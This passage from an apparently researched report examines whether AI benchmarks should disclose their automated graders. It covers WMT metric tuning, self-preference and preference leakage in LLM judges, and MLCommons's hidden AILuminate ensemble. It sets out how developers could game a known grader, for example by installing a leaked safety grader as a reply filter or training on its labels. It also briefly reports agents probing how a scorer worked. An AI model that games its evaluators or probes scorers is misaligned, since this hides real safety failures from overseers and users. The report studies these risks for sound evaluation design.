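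Milder tuning seemed less harmful. Pombal and colleagues also trained small models on 80,000 examples, using a metric to select them from a pool of ten million. Selecting with CometKiwi improved the results on every metric they tried, including the two simple ones that count matching text. Here, using a known grader seems to have improved the developer's system, and the main harm was that nobody could tell which metric had selected the best data.

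The organisers of the 2025 competition tried to make the ranking harder to game by averaging five graders. They kept CometKiwi-XL, added XCOMET-XL and a newer MetricX, and had two general language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, score translations with a published method called GEMBA-ESA. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) released the results in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* and warned that some entrants had optimised for these metrics. Some had used GEMBA-ESA as a source of training rewards.

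*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges scored Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, considerably lower than the best systems, although it had come first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. The judges preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro, which beat the other systems in 14 language pairs. Of the 36 teams, 11 reported using minimum Bayes risk decoding and nine reported using quality estimation separately.

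The individual scores suggest that averaging five graders hid a disagreement between them. These are the figures for English to Czech:

| Grader | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.633 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.639 | 0.574 |
| MetricX-24 (closer to zero is better) | −5.5 | −6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Command A | 83.7 | 83.8 |

All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, while both language models scored Gemini higher, Command A only very narrowly. The graders split the same way on Egyptian Arabic, where GPT-4.1 scored Gemini 9.5 points higher. The organisers named all five graders, yet only the trained metrics gave much higher scores to the system that people liked less. One plausible reason is that the trained metrics are small and free to run, so developers can use them millions of times during training, and naming a grader may therefore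 do the most harm when it is also cheap to run.

The organisers' summary of Shy-hunyuan-MT lists preference training but not the use of metrics to choose among drafts, so the ranking gap doesn't prove deliberate tuning to the official graders. The gap could have other causes. Language models may give higher scores to translations by other language models, regardless of quality. The human scores are also noisy, since the correlation between annotators on shared material ranged from 0.17 to 0.96 depending on the language. But such noise is very unlikely to produce the same large gap in so many languages.

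Because the graders were named, readers could check whether GPT-4.1 and Command A, which also took part as translators, favored their own output. For Czech, GPT-4.1 rated Gemini higher than itself, and Command A rated several other systems higher than itself.

The automatic ranking mattered even though human judges could correct it, because it determined which systems they saw. The organisers could put only about 18 systems per language pair through human evaluation, and they chose them by automatic rank. A team that tuned hard to the metrics was therefore more likely to reach the human judges, possibly at the expense of a better system. For entries left out of the human evaluation, the automatic rank became the official result.

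**Correcting the scores afterwards.** Pombal and colleagues propose a method that learns how COMET's scores normally relate to those of other metrics, using systems that had not been tuned to COMET. It then predicts the score COMET would have given the tuned system if that relationship still held. On the 2024 data, the method agreed with human rankings more often than the alternatives, but in the main test it beat COMET itself only very slightly, by 0.8278 to 0.8277 over all comparisons involving Tower-v2 and by 0.6846 to 0.6775 over those with the strongest rivals. None of the other single metrics they tried did better than COMET on either measure.

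The method works only if the evaluator knows which metric the developer used. The diagnosis was possible because WMT asks every team to describe its approach. Most commercial leaderboards have no such rule. Teams also still build graders into their systems. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) includes a prompt instructing the team's own pairwise graders to ignore the order and length of the translations.

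### Why the record cannot isolate the name

In each of these cases, developers gained several kinds of information or access at once.

| | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | WMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the graders | Public | Hidden | Public, with changes between years |
| Grading method | Public prompt | Whatever each voter prefers | Published metrics and prompts |
| Test questions | Public and fixed | New every day, with many repeats | Hidden until the test |
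| Practice scores | Anyone could buy them | Private tests for some developers | Unlimited from metrics with public weights |

No two columns differ only in the first row. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena differ in whether developers knew the grader, but also in whether it was a machine, whether the questions stayed the same and who could practise. WMT's entrants may not have known the exact set of graders when they built their systems. The WMT (2025) call for a related task on shrinking translation models referred only to the "LLM-as-a-judge framework" of the main competition. But by then GEMBA-ESA and most of the trained metrics had been public for a year or more, so entrants had good candidates to practise on.

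Incentives changed along with the information. AlpacaEval was a development tool before it was a leaderboard, and Willison notes that a high place on Chatbot Arena could influence billions of dollars of investment. A developer with that much to gain will look for weaknesses in any grader, named or not. The system under test may look for them too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in one test seemed driven mainly by an interest in how its scorer worked.

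These cases offer a few clues about whether naming the grader makes gaming easier. The AlpacaEval entries whose scores fell most after the length correction appear to have used PairRM, Tower-v2 used COMET, and nobody tuning for Chatbot Arena knew any of the voters. In all three cases, developers could raise their scores without having the exact official grader. The small transfer between Prometheus and InstructScore suggests that having the exact grader does matter.

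These clues also come from a biased sample. People noticed the problems at AlpacaEval and WMT because the scores were public and could be compared with human judgements. A leaderboard that hid its grader, answers and methods might have had just as much score inflation, with no evidence for outsiders to find. The record contains no well-documented leaderboard of that kind for comparison.

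## Faults that outsiders found in disclosed graders

Researchers can examine a grader only if they can run it or read its verdicts, so most of the evidence for disclosure comes from commercially available models and from benchmarks that published their grading in full. Outsiders have found several kinds of fault in these graders, but knowing the grader's name mattered for only some of them.

### Separating self-preference from quality

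If a grader picks its own answers over a rival's 70% of the time, it may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a win rate alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. To separate them, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the grader's score for its own answers with a "gold" judgement of the same answers, and treats the difference as self-preference.

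In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) try to fix a remaining problem. A model that gets a question wrong may not recognise the right answer either, so it may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. They took questions the grader had got wrong and measured how likely it was to vote for its own answer over a better one. They then replaced the grader's answer with another model's wrong answer and measured again. They count only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

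Across 37,448 comparisons, this control left only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by the older methods. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own answer 35.5% of the vote on MMLU questions it had got wrong, just 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own answer 65.4%, and 23.3 points of that remained after the control, though on only 58 questions. The same model showed no self-preference on mathematics problems. Evaluators usually choose large models as graders, so an average that includes many small ones may understate the problem.

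A grader can also favour answers from models in its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families grade answers from all four. The models made 9,312 judgements, none of them on their own answers. The researchers took one family's answers at a time and compared the support they got from different graders, because comparing a grader's support for its own family with its support for the other three makes graders from strong families look biased.

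| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's grader | Average support from the other graders | Bias by the obvious statistic | Corrected bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 points | 7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 points | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 points | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 points | 3.4 points |

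After correction, Qwen and Yi have the same bias, although the obvious statistic makes Qwen look badly biased and Yi look fair. The average bias is 6.7 points, larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent systems in an AlpacaEval top ten. The comparison is rough because AlpacaEval measures every system against a baseline. Familiarity seems to explain part of the bias. Graders could more easily predict text from their own model family, and adjusting for this reduced the bias by 61%.

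It is unclear how much a detailed rubric reduces self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that graders favoured themselves even with objective criteria, and that GPT-5, the worst case, could be 20 times more likely to overrate its own outputs than those of unrelated models. Such a ratio can arise even when errors are rare, so we can't infer from it how many points GPT-5 gained. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, graders with a rubric ranked their own medical answers 1.22 places higher than other graders did, and the difference was 1.26 places without a rubric.

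Other recent tests found no self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), a raw gap in favour of the graders' own selections disappeared after the analysis adjusted for quality and excluded two graders that could barely tell good work from bad. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) also found none when two models graded each other with a strict rubric, but notes that testing one model per family cannot rule it out. A bonus of several points for a grader's own family is therefore plausible in pairwise grading, but less certain in grading against a rubric.

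None of these studies needed an evaluator to name its grader, because the researchers chose models they could run. But a reader needs the name to apply the findings to a particular leaderboard, such as FrontierScience, where GPT-5 grades OpenAI models. If an evaluator hid the name but published the answers and verdicts, outsiders could regrade the answers and might notice that one model family had received unusually favourable verdicts. They could not tell whether the grader was favouring models related to it or judging answers by different criteria.

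### Systems trained on text from the grader's family

A grader's preferences can benefit an unrelated system if the system's developer trained it on text the grader wrote. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions without chat training because that training might already have included other companies' text. The three large models then graded the copies against each other on questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

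Suppose a copy has a win rate of *w* when its teacher does the grading and *v* when the rival copy's teacher does. Its leakage is

(*w* − *m*)/*m*, where *m* = (*w* + *v*)/2,

and the score for a pair of copies is the average of their two leakages. If each copy wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other's, the score is 20%.

Scores ranged from 18.4% to 37.1% for GPT-4o paired with Gemini, from 13.1% to 25.4% for Llama paired with Gemini, and from −1.5% to 2.3% for GPT-4o paired with Llama. The near-zero scores for the last pair do not prove that those two graders were fair, because the score measures only differences between graders, and GPT-4o and Llama may favor similar answers. An outsider who used Llama to check a leaderboard graded by GPT-4o might miss a fault that a check with Gemini would reveal.

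The leak also persisted when a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's or Gemini's text wrote the training text for a new Mistral model. The average score was 19.3% to 22.3%, compared with 23.6% for direct training. A developer could therefore train a model on a data set that carries a grader's preferences without knowing where they came from. The score fell to 8.9% when the graders were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are closely related to the models that wrote the text, and to 2.8% when they were older related models.

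Much of what leaks seems to be style. The graders recognised their students' answers little better than chance, but a small classifier trained to identify the teacher was right 82.4% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Li and colleagues looked for the same effect on a real leaderboard. Three Vicuna models, which they class as students of GPT-4, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model was the grader, than on Chatbot Arena. This is weak evidence, since it covers only three models and the leaderboards use different questions. The check was possible only because both AlpacaEval's grader and Vicuna's origins were public. Most developers do not disclose their training data, so the grader's name alone is usually not enough to check for leakage.

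### Verdicts that the rubric did not explain

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether a grader's overall verdicts follow from its own scores on each criterion. They used Arena-Hard's 500 questions and a rubric with five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each comparison, the grader scored the criteria separately and then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues fitted the regression

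*o* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*f*₁ + … + *β*₅*f*₅ + *ε*,

where *o* is the overall verdict, the *f*s are the criterion scores and *ε* is the remainder. They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores. "Schematic adherence" is the share of the variation in verdicts that the better of the two fits explains.

The unexplained share was 26.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 44.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was 51.9% for QwQ-32B and 70.8% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, two open-weight models that reasoned before grading. Without reasoning, these figures rose to about 60% and as much as 90.5%.

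Not all of this is noise, because the prompt told graders to decide how much each criterion should count for the task at hand. A regression with fixed weights would therefore leave some verdicts unexplained even if the grader followed its instructions perfectly. The software also failed to extract scores from roughly 8% to 40% of DeepSeek's replies, depending on the setup, and recorded those replies as ties by default. For GPT-4o-mini, it failed on fewer than one reply in a thousand. Even so, the graders differ enough that a reader would want to know which one produced a score.

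The effect on the rankings was much smaller. After Arena-Hard's usual conversion of verdicts into ratings, the regression explained 99.8% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the underlying uncertainty. That is partly right, but averaging over 500 questions also removes random error, as it should. When they had the criteria graded one at a time, the scores changed a lot but the models' order stayed largely the same.

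The five criteria are harder to defend because most of them ranked the models almost identically, with correlations above 0.93. A reader could learn little from the safety scores, for example, that the style scores did not already show. Finding this required the questions, the answers and a grader's criterion scores, but not the name of Arena-Hard's official grader, which was not among the four models tested.

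### Graders that could not answer the questions

A grader's accuracy depends heavily on whether it knows the answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had finance professionals write 160 questions with reference answers. Experts then marked 1,200 answers from six models, some to these questions and some to problems from MT-Bench. Krumdick and colleagues measured how well five of the models agreed with the experts, using Cohen's kappa:

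*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0. The table shows three of the graders choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer.

| Grader | Had the grader answered the question correctly? | No reference | Grader's own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
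| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

On questions it could not answer, GPT-4o graded less accurately when given its own answer as a reference than when given none. A correct human reference almost closed the gap. A reference written by a model also helped if a person had checked it. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the graders' average agreement was 0.69 when they were given human references, 0.61 with verified answers from GPT-4o, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references altered to be wrong. Correct references also reduced self-preference, measured here as a grader's tendency to accept its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers.

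These results suggest that an outsider who knows which model graded a benchmark can give that model the benchmark's questions, see which ones it gets wrong, and treat its grades on those with suspicion. The outsider also needs access to the questions and the exact version of the model.

MT-Bench had a more basic fault in the reference answers it gave its grader, which GPT-4 had written for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. After Inflection AI raised the issue, Krumdick and colleagues checked the answers and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. Anyone with the reference answers could have found these errors without knowing which model did the grading.

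Readers who know a grader's name can also look up how it performs elsewhere. Norman and colleagues tested their 21 graders on three sets of human-labelled or verified comparisons. The table gives kappa for six of the graders.

| Grader | MT-Bench (human preferences) | JudgeBench (objectively correct answers) | RewardBench (chosen over rejected answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
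| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.809 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.396 | 0.325 | 0.622 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |

Llama 3.3 70B, the grader for Auto-ARGUE, came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, so a good result on human preferences does not show that a grader can recognise a correct answer. Norman and colleagues turned off the built-in reasoning of the newer models, so GPT-5.4 might do better in normal use.

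Norman and colleagues also warn that percentage agreement makes graders look more reliable than they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons, but its kappa was only 0.511. They attribute the gap to agreement by chance, but that explains only part of it, since 84.9% agreement with a one-in-three chance baseline gives a kappa of 0.77. Much of the rest is probably because the percentage leaves out comparisons that people called a tie.

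Public testing can also find little sign of a suspected fault. None of the 21 graders showed a correlation above 0.011 between the difference in answer length and the verdict, so a simple preference for long answers may be less of a problem than it was for AlpacaEval. However, the test used only ordinary answers and one pairwise prompt, and training against recent graders still made answers much longer.

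### Rankings under a different grader

In their experiment, Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of model families for the grading panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel. They did not re-rank a published leaderboard. Li and colleagues considered regrading every entry on a published leaderboard with other models, but concluded that this would take too much computing.

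The clearest published case of a ranking that depended on the grader is English to Czech translation at WMT in 2025. CometKiwi-XL ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-4.1 ranked them the other way round. Some changes of grader make no difference, as in a small check on AlpacaEval.

Switching to another version of the same grader can change its performance as much as switching providers. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have nearly identical kappas on MT-Bench, but GPT-5.4 scores almost twice as high as GPT-4o on JudgeBench. Position bias, measured as how far the first answer's win rate departs from 50%, was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If an evaluator disclosed only "Gemini 2.5", readers could not tell which figure applied.

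Even an exact version is useful only while the model can still be used. Li and colleagues had to switch from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.0 for a later experiment because the older model was no longer available.

### What an appointed auditor could have found

An outside audit needs access to the grader or its records, which an evaluator can grant privately without publishing a name.

| Fault | What someone needs to find it | Could an appointed auditor find it? |
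|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | The grader's identity and verdicts, and other models' verdicts on the same answers | Yes |
| Preference leakage | The grader's identity and the developers' training data | Yes, if developers open their records |
| Verdicts the rubric does not explain | Logs of criterion scores and overall verdicts | Yes |
| Low accuracy on hard questions | The grader, the questions and expert verdicts | Yes, if someone pays the experts |
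| Wrong reference answers | The references and someone able to check them | Yes |

An auditor with access to developers' records would be better placed to find preference leakage than the public, which rarely learns what a system was trained on. But an auditor might not have looked for the other faults. Nobody had appointed Inflection AI or Krumdick and colleagues to check MT-Bench, and an auditor hired to examine the grader might well have trusted the answer key. Of the faults described here, the errors in that key are the most likely to have been found only because anyone could look. Volunteers also started the work on the length correction for AlpacaEval.

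Auditors can also get the analysis wrong. Roytburg and colleagues reran four published experiments on self-preference, partly with data the original researchers had released. In one, GPT-4 seemed to show strong self-preference because it gave its own weaker news summaries 49.2% of the vote, but it gave other models' weaker summaries 17.8 points more. An auditor who used the accepted method in 2024 would probably have reported a bias that wasn't there, and if the verdicts had been private, no outsider could have corrected the report. In the four-family experiment, the obvious statistic would have led an auditor to wrongly clear Yi.

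Researchers developed both corrections on models of their own choosing, so an auditor can now apply them to a hidden grader. Letting outsiders recheck the result is harder when it concerns self-preference, because they have to know which of the tested systems are related to the grader, and that reveals its family. They can recheck an audit of rubric-following with only anonymous logs, and an audit of the answer key with only the references.

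## What evaluators publish and what they withhold

Outsiders can examine a grader only as far as its evaluator allows, and evaluators have adopted very different policies. MLCommons, which runs a safety benchmark for chatbots, hides its grader to stop developers exploiting it. STREAM, a standard for safety reports, calls for evaluators to name the grader and explain how they checked it. MLCommons and the STREAM team both give reasons, but neither has measured how its policy affects scores or the number of errors outsiders find.

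### AILuminate's hidden ensemble

MLCommons is a non-profit association that grew out of the MLPerf tests of computing speed. Its AILuminate benchmark tests whether chatbots resist requests for dangerous or illegal help. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which sends a system 12,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and defamation. An automated grader marks each reply as "violating" or "nonviolating" under a written standard. The system's score is the percentage of violating replies, so lower is better.

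The top grade, "Excellent", requires a score of 0.1% or less, which allows at most 12 violating replies. The other four grades depend on the ratio

*S*\* = system's score / reference score.

The reference score comes from the weaker of the two best-scoring open systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A ratio of up to 0.5 is rated "Very Good", and a ratio of 3 or more is rated "Poor".

The grader is an ensemble of several models. Some are open guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe and which MLCommons trained further for the benchmark. Others are general language models that follow written grading instructions. Ghosh and colleagues chose an ensemble because a single off-the-shelf grader might be biased towards its own developer's systems. They list models they considered, including LlamaGuard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and the Llama and Mistral families, but do not say which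 they selected.

They describe the training process in outline. Several AI systems answered practice prompts, three human raters labelled each answer, and the majority decided. MLCommons then adjusted each model's verdicts with a threshold on its uncertainty, measured by the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where the sum covers the probabilities that the model assigns to "safe" and "unsafe". With natural logarithms, a model that is 99% sure has an entropy of 0.06, and one that is 60% sure has an entropy of 0.67. Moving the threshold makes a model more or less ready to call an answer unsafe. A final rule combines the models' verdicts, and MLCommons picked the rule mainly for missing few violations and giving repeatable results.

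MLCommons withholds the exact models in its evaluator ensemble, the training data and the rule for combining the models. It says it is worried that a developer could build the ensemble into a chatbot, which would then get a perfect score "despite being less than perfectly safe".

### How a grader becomes a filter

A guard model normally checks a chatbot's replies before the user sees them. If it classifies a reply as unsafe, the software replaces that reply with a refusal. Developers use such filters in ordinary products, and testing a chatbot together with its filter is fine unless the same model also grades the test.

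Suppose a chatbot gives 600 unsafe replies to the 12,000 official prompts, a true rate of 5%. The grader flags 95% of the unsafe replies (570) and mistakenly flags 2% of the safe ones (228), for a score of 6.65%. The developer then installs an exact copy of the grader as a filter, which replaces all 798 flagged replies with refusals. If the grader accepts every refusal, the score falls to zero and the chatbot earns "Excellent". But the 30 unsafe replies that the grader missed still reach the user, so the true rate is 0.25%, two and a half times the limit for that grade.

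Most of the improvement in this example is real, since the true rate of unsafe replies falls from 5% to 0.25%. But the benchmark can no longer measure the remaining 0.25%, because every developer with a copy of the grader would score zero, however many unsafe replies the grader missed. The score would also leave out the 228 unnecessary refusals, because AILuminate counts only violating replies.

The filter would probably also work less well in daily use than in the test. Ghosh and colleagues say that it is easy to train a good grader for a benchmark because the prompts are a bounded, known set, and that this makes the grader much less useful elsewhere. A developer who copied the grader would get the most protection on the prompts that determine the published grade.

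A leak could also lower honest developers' grades. If two small open systems installed the leaked grader, the reference score would fall to nearly zero. Other systems would then have very high ratios and could drop to "Poor" without becoming any less safe.

### Failure modes 025 and 029

Ghosh and colleagues list more than 50 ways a benchmark can become unreliable, along with possible remedies and which of those remedies MLCommons adopted. Two entries concern developers who get hold of the grader.

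In failure mode 025, developers put the grader, or other information about the correct answers, inside the system under test. The filter in the example above does this. The adopted remedy is "Do not make evaluator or ground truth publicly available."

In failure mode 029, developers use the grader to produce training data. For example, a developer could have the chatbot answer thousands of prompts, label the answers with the grader, and train the chatbot to avoid answers like those it flags. MLCommons's remedy is essentially to keep the grader and the answers private.

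The second method, training, is harder to detect than a filter, which is a separate component that the developer has to keep running. Training leaves no copy of the grader in the product, so an inspector who examined the finished chatbot might see only a model that had received a lot of safety training. Training can also push the chatbot's replies into forms that the grader was never checked on, as with the invented refusals described earlier.

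The register lists two alternatives that would have removed the need for secrecy. One is to use only human graders. Ghosh and colleagues accept that people usually give the best judgements, but consider human grading hard to scale and repeat. With three raters per reply, as in the training data, one official test would require 36,000 judgements. The other alternative is to look up each answer in a table of correct ones, which is impossible when a chatbot can reply in any words.

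MLCommons also refuses to run evaluations on demand, to address failure mode 046, in which developers can repeat the benchmark as often as they like. AILuminate therefore withholds query access to the grader as well as its identity and weights, so even if nobody has gamed it, any of these three restrictions could be the reason. A developer who learned the names of the models would still have to guess the extra training, the thresholds and the rule for combining them.

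The policy is therefore poor evidence that disclosing only a grader's name is dangerous, though it better supports the claim that a private, specially trained grader can stay private.

### What outsiders can and cannot check

MLCommons publishes much more than it withholds. Anyone can read the definitions of the 12 hazards and the guidance for borderline cases. Under that guidance, for example, a fictional bank robber may encourage an accomplice, but a chatbot may not encourage its user to rob a bank. MLCommons also publishes the scoring formula, the grade boundaries and ModelBench, the software that runs the test.

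Ghosh and colleagues made a tenth of the 12,000 practice prompts public and offered the rest on request. The official prompts are confidential, and MLCommons keeps more in reserve to rotate in and to look for signs that developers have tuned to the old ones. A developer therefore knows the rubric and the style of the questions, but not the grader or the official prompts.

With this material, a developer could hire raters, train a substitute grader on the public standard and use it to improve a chatbot. This would be legitimate work towards the benchmark's stated aims, but it would also raise the official score by exploiting any errors the substitute shares with the real ensemble. Since the ensemble includes open guard models, and developers use such models in their products, some overlap may already exist by accident.

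Outsiders are less able to check the grader's errors. Ghosh and colleagues write that grader error was the largest source of uncertainty they had observed, and that a system's range of plausible scores can span more than one grade. They designed the ensemble to miss as few violations as possible, and say that "it has a high false-unsafe rate" as a result. Yet their register lists as adopted a remedy under which the grader reliably rates few acceptable replies as unacceptable. These statements seem to contradict each other, though the writers may have had different thresholds in mind. Nobody outside MLCommons can run the grader to find out.

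MLCommons expects the comparison with reference systems to cancel much of this error, because the grader also flags too many of those systems' replies. That works if the grader makes similar mistakes on every system. According to the register, it may not, and a possible remedy is to analyse the grader's failures on each system statistically and prominently disclose any bias. Readers would learn more about the fairness of a grade from that disclosure than from the names of the models, and developers would have much less to copy.

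Self-preference is another error that outsiders cannot check. The candidate models for the ensemble include some from Meta and Google, and MLCommons tested systems from both companies. An ensemble probably dilutes any favouritism, but readers do not know which companies' models are in it or how much each model's vote counts.

Secrecy may also favour insiders, an objection Kleinberg and Raghavan raised against secret rules in general. MLCommons developed AILuminate in an open working group, and employees of NVIDIA, Meta and Google co-wrote the paper on it. Some people at these companies may know more about the ensemble than their competitors do.

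### Rules against raising the score

Besides secrecy, MLCommons relies on rules that discourage any technique likely to raise test performance without a matching gain in safety. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a developer who analyses the topics in the hazard categories and tunes a chatbot to refuse questions about them. A developer who uses such a technique may be excluded from the benchmark. These rules come very close to a ban on gaming as defined here.

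The example also shows why the rule is hard to enforce. Safety training normally teaches a chatbot to refuse requests for help with bombs or fraud, which are topics in the hazard categories. Under selective refusal, the chatbot also refuses harmless questions on those topics. AILuminate's score does not measure refusals of harmless questions, so MLCommons would need separate evidence that a developer had broken the rule.

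A second rule, which is easier to check, requires the system a developer advertises to have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. This rule would have covered the mismatched Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena. It also makes a copied grader less attractive as a filter, because the developer would have to keep it in the product and accept the unnecessary refusals. It does not stop a developer from using the grader in training, since the advertised and tested systems would be identical.

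The licence for the sample prompts prohibits training on them. MLCommons can enforce its rules through technical checks and periodic declarations from developers. It can respond to violations by withdrawing the right to use its trademarks, publishing corrections or permanently banning a system, even if the violation was accidental. These penalties matter most to companies that want to advertise their grade, which also have the strongest reason to game it.

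MLCommons appears to have continued withholding the names of the models in its grader. In June 2026, its website still described the grader only as a tuned ensemble of safety evaluation models and gave no reason for not naming them. The site also described all 12,000 practice prompts as public, whereas the 2025 paper had made only a tenth available without a request.

MLCommons has since built a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. It measures how much worse a system performs under attack than on ordinary prompts. It uses the same evaluation and grading logic as the original benchmark, so a leak of the grader would damage both. A chatbot that filtered its replies through the leaked grader would score zero with and without the attacks, so it would look perfectly resistant to them.

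### STREAM and the case for naming the grader

AI companies publish reports on whether their new models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. These reports often omit basic details of the tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard with 28 criteria for what such a report should contain. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report can earn a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

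Three of the criteria apply when a model grades the answers.

| Subject | Minimum, for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| The grading model | The base model used | Any fine-tuning or other changes that could affect the results |
| The grading process | A brief description of the rubric, the instructions and how the grader judged answers | A sample prompt, redacted if necessary, whether the grader scored answers more than once, and how the evaluator combined the scores |
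| Validation | Whether the evaluator compared the grader with human experts, with another grader or with nothing | A measure of agreement and whether it covers all or some of the test, or an explanation of why nobody did the comparison |

McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to name the grading model because its abilities and settings affect how accurately it grades. They mention that graders may favour models from their own family. They ask about repeated scoring because a single run includes random variation. In their sample text of good practice, the evaluator takes the median of five scores for each question. Three microbiologists regrade 192 of the 1,920 answers, and their grades have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the automated ones.

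STREAM's criterion on naming may be too loose, because it does not explicitly require the exact model version. McCaslin and colleagues give "Gemini 2.5" as an example of a base model, but Norman and colleagues found that the Pro and Flash versions differed greatly in position bias. A careful evaluator would still give the exact version, since full credit requires any detail about modifications that could affect replication.

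An evaluator that did no validation can also get full credit for it by briefly explaining why. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to assess only how well a report describes its tests, so a high score is not evidence that a grader is accurate. A weak evaluation can score highly if the report is candid about its weaknesses.

The standard is still a useful measure outside its intended field. FrontierScience would do well on the first criterion, since it names GPT-5 and the reasoning setting. GDPval would probably get half a point for describing its grader as "based on GPT-5-high". GDP.xlsx and AILuminate would get no points, although both publish a good deal about how they grade.

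### What third-party attestation covers

STREAM lets a company leave a sensitive detail out of its public report without losing points if it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute. The company must also say in the report what it shared, and the independent party provides a statement about it.

McCaslin and colleagues designed the exception mainly for information that could help someone misuse AI, such as details of a pathogen or of a method for getting around safeguards, and for proprietary methods. They do not mention the risk that developers will tune to a named grader. They refer to companies that tested many model variants and overfitted to benchmarks, and they warn that similar problems might arise in safety testing, but they propose fuller reporting in response.

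The exception could also cover a grader's name, because a company may use it whenever it reasonably believes that publication would not be in the public interest. An evaluator worried about gaming could make that argument, but its strength would depend on how much disclosing the name adds to score inflation, which the standard doesn't address.

STREAM and AILuminate deal with different relationships between the developer and the grader, so their opposite positions on naming the grader don't necessarily conflict. MLCommons grades systems that other organisations built, and hiding the grader keeps information from people who could exploit it. A company that reports on its own model often chooses and runs the grader itself, so leaving the grader's name out of the report would hide nothing from the developer and would only keep the public from checking the work.

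A chatbot company wants a good grade on AILuminate, but in a test for dangerous abilities, a company that wants to release its model may prefer a low score. It can get one by choosing a grader that gives too little credit or by making little effort to draw out what the model can do. McCaslin and colleagues warn that evaluators may pick scoring methods that make results look favourable. Publishing the grader's name makes this kind of manipulation harder.

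The distinction is less clear when a company hires an outside evaluator that uses the same grader for several clients. The other clients would then learn from one client's report which model will grade them. Attestation could help here by letting an independent party confirm the choice of grader without publishing it.

### Official guidance on automated grading

Government bodies have also begun to publish advice on automated evaluation. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued guidance for outside evaluators, particularly those who run tests designed by others. It covers in some detail how to choose and check graders, but has no advice on whether to publish their names.

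On quality, the guidance advises evaluators to decide deliberately whether a task suits automated grading, because they may otherwise come to favour tasks that a machine can score. They should compare the grader's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample, and check the grader for bias and calibration. They may also use several graders or rubrics and measure how well these agree. The guidance also suggests prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a small set of human grades to correct an estimate based on many automated ones.

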